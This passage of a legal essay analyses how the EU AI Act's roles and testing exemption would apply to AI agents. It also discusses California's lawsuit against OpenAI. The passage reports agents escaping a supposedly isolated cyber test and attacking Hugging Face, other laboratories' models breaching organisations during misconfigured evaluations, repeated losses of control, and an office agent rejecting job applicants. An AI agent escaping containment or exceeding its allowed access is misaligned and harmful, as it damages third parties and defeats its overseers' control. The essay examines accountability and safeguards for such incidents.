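The Act's main duties begin when a provider places a model or system on the market or puts a system into service. Placing on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if it is free. Putting into service means supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or using it oneself in the EU, for its intended purpose.

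Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. This is reasonable because a company can't show that a product works without testing it. But the exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", meaning temporary tests of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Article 60 permits these tests for high-risk systems if the company meets conditions such as having a testing plan, registering the test and obtaining the participants' informed consent.

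Schnurr finds no equivalent route for general-purpose models. A test of such a model therefore either falls under the exemption or may trigger the full duties, and it can be hard to tell which. Developers often put unreleased models on public comparison sites, send a random share of users to a new version, or give selected customers a private preview. Treating every test as a release would burden developers heavily, but treating none as a release would let a company have many people using a model that it still called unfinished.

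Models that a company uses only internally raise a similar question. Recital 97 indicates that the model duties do not apply to a company's own model if it meets all of these conditions:

- the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others;
- the use does not affect people's rights;
- the model does not have systemic risk.

The last condition should prevent a laboratory from using this exception for its most advanced models, but the laboratory might still claim the testing exemption. If its engineers use an unreleased agent to write code and study its mistakes as they go, they are both using the agent and testing it, and the Act's authorities would have to decide which of the two to treat it as.

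### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' cyber capabilities in an environment that should have been isolated from the internet. Hundreds of agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. City & State Pennsylvania's *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that two models were involved and that OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol at the time.

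The European Commission was questioning OpenAI about safety incidents by November, but its questions do not establish how the Act's roles apply, so that has to be inferred. The Act applies to an American test only if the model or its output has a sufficient connection to the EU.

OpenAI developed the models, but it would be the provider only of versions it had placed on the EU market. California's lawyers call the versions in the attack "experimental", which suggests that they were not the ones on sale. OpenAI also looks like the deployer, because it ran the agents under its own authority. That role would add few duties, since most deployer duties concern high-risk systems and the list of high-risk purposes does not include hacking. Hugging Face was the victim and had no role in the test.

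The testing exemption might have ended when the agents escaped. OpenAI could argue that it planned a simulated test and never chose to run one in real-world conditions. An authority could reply that an environment from which agents could reach the internet was not really a simulation. The authority's reading would be better for safety because it gives a laboratory a reason to check that its test environment is contained, but OpenAI's is closer to the text, which seems to describe planned trials.

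OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the code requires signatories to assess the risks of cyber offence and loss of control, and to evaluate models in ways that reveal what they can do with tools. It therefore encourages tests of hacking ability. Discouraging such tests would be perverse, but the more realistic a laboratory makes them, the more important its containment becomes.

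OpenAI described the attack as a "warning shot" and as evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company also admitted it had not monitored the agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The company promised better isolation and stronger controls.

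Even if no human directed the attack, that doesn't excuse much. The same is true of the failure of TSB's computers, which nobody at the bank directed. Thompson would ask whether OpenAI's managers should have expected an escape, even if they could not have predicted the target.

### Misconfigured tests at other laboratories

Other developers have had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta have said their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced its cases to misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Google's models were reportedly involved in similar breaches, and an outside contractor, Irregular, reportedly ran some of the tests.

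"Misconfigured" is a more useful word than "rogue" because it implies that somebody made a mistake in setting up the test, but it doesn't identify who. If a contractor builds the test network and the laboratory supplies the model and its instructions, each can say it relied on the other to keep the agent away from real targets.

The table applies the Act's roles to both arrangements. The entries are inferences from the Act's definitions, and assume that the Act applies.

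| | Laboratory runs the test | Contractor runs the test |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the provider? | The laboratory, if the version is already on the EU market; otherwise probably nobody yet | The same, unless giving the contractor access counts as supplying the model |
| Who is the deployer? | The laboratory | The contractor, or the laboratory if it keeps control of the agents |
| Does the testing exemption apply? | Probably, before release, if the test stays in a simulated environment | Probably, on the same condition |
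| Who must check the isolation? | No role clearly settles this before release | Whoever accepts the job in the contract |

The laboratory would probably not become a provider just by giving a contractor access for a safety test, because that doesn't look much like a sale. Such access is closer to the private previews that Schnurr describes, though the contractor is there to find faults rather than to use the product.

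The TSB case suggests a better rule for the last row. The law could require a laboratory executive to ask a contractor how it knew that every target in a test was fake, much as the PRA expected Abarca to question TSB's supplier. Without such a duty, both firms would have an excuse if their contract didn't address this.

### California's case against OpenAI

California has taken an approach that does not depend on roles. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* in the San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties that the state has not yet named. On its first page, his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws that are not specific to AI, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance.

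The complaint treats what the agents did as OpenAI's own conduct. It refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and rejects the idea that a rogue AI was to blame. The California Attorney General makes these main allegations about responsibility:

- The attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.
- OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed safeguards during experiments that it includes in its public models.
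- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other parties' resources.
- It learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
- It misled its customers and the public about how strictly it controlled its tests.

According to the complaint, OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The California Attorney General's press release about the case, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), calls these "cyber incidents". The term may mislead readers, because these are not 80 separately confirmed attacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out.

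The state wants civil penalties, a court order to stop the conduct, and any profits that OpenAI made from it. The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could reach a much larger figure by counting violations differently, for example by counting misleading statements. On the simple count, though, the penalty would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. An order to change how it tests its models would matter far more.

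OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. His first point is a better argument for suing or regulating other laboratories than for excusing OpenAI. Showing that its precautions were as good as any other laboratory's might help OpenAI, but the complaint also accuses it of breaking its own internal policies.

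These are all allegations. When IBTimes UK reported on the case, soon after the filing, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke California law or created a public nuisance.

The case avoids the testing gap because neither claim depends on whether the models were on the market. But each claim has limits as a general rule for agents. The claim about misleading statements depends partly on what OpenAI promised, so it would be weaker against a laboratory that had promised nothing. In the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. That would be harder to argue about an agent that rejected 250 job applicants than about hundreds of agents attacking other companies' computers.

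### Whether agents need a new role

Bonta's argument is also the simplest case against creating a new legal category. "Whether it's a car or a toy," he told reporters, the law requires proper safeguards when building or testing things that can hurt people. On this view, a firm that runs an agent is responsible for it, as it is for its other equipment. Reed and colleagues similarly leave primary responsibility with the user of the AI.

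The Act's definition of a deployer fits this view well, because a firm can use an agent under its authority without having approved every step. The German employer gave the office agent access to the inbox and could have revoked that access. A new role for agents might only add another party for the others to blame.

The Hugging Face attack is an easy case for this argument because OpenAI made the models, designed the test and ran the agents. The office agent is a harder case because the employer could not have known how the agent would interpret an instruction to clear an inbox, and the supplier could not have seen what was in the inbox. Two existing roles can still cover this case if the supplier must build the agent to ask before it makes a decision about a person, and the employer must limit the agent's access and check what it does.

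The argument is weaker on timing, because California could sue only after the agents had attacked somebody. In September, Bonta and a coalition of attorneys general had asked Congress to go beyond the laws he later used against OpenAI. According to the California Attorney General, they wanted mandatory federal oversight of safety testing, government-led investigations of incidents, and experienced leaders who can make critical safety decisions without having to maximise profit. These measures would add duties without requiring a new role.

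EU lawmakers could do something similar by making some of a provider's duties begin when a laboratory first tests a model that may be able to carry out cyberattacks. The laboratory would have to show beforehand that the environment was isolated and that someone was watching the agents and could shut them down. Schnurr's worry about burdening ordinary tests is a good reason to limit the rule to the most capable models, which few companies make. For agents already in use, the Act could require a deployer that discovers its agent doing high-risk work to either stop it or take on the duties for that work. The employer would then have to answer for what it did after finding the 250 rejections, whether or not it had intended any of them.
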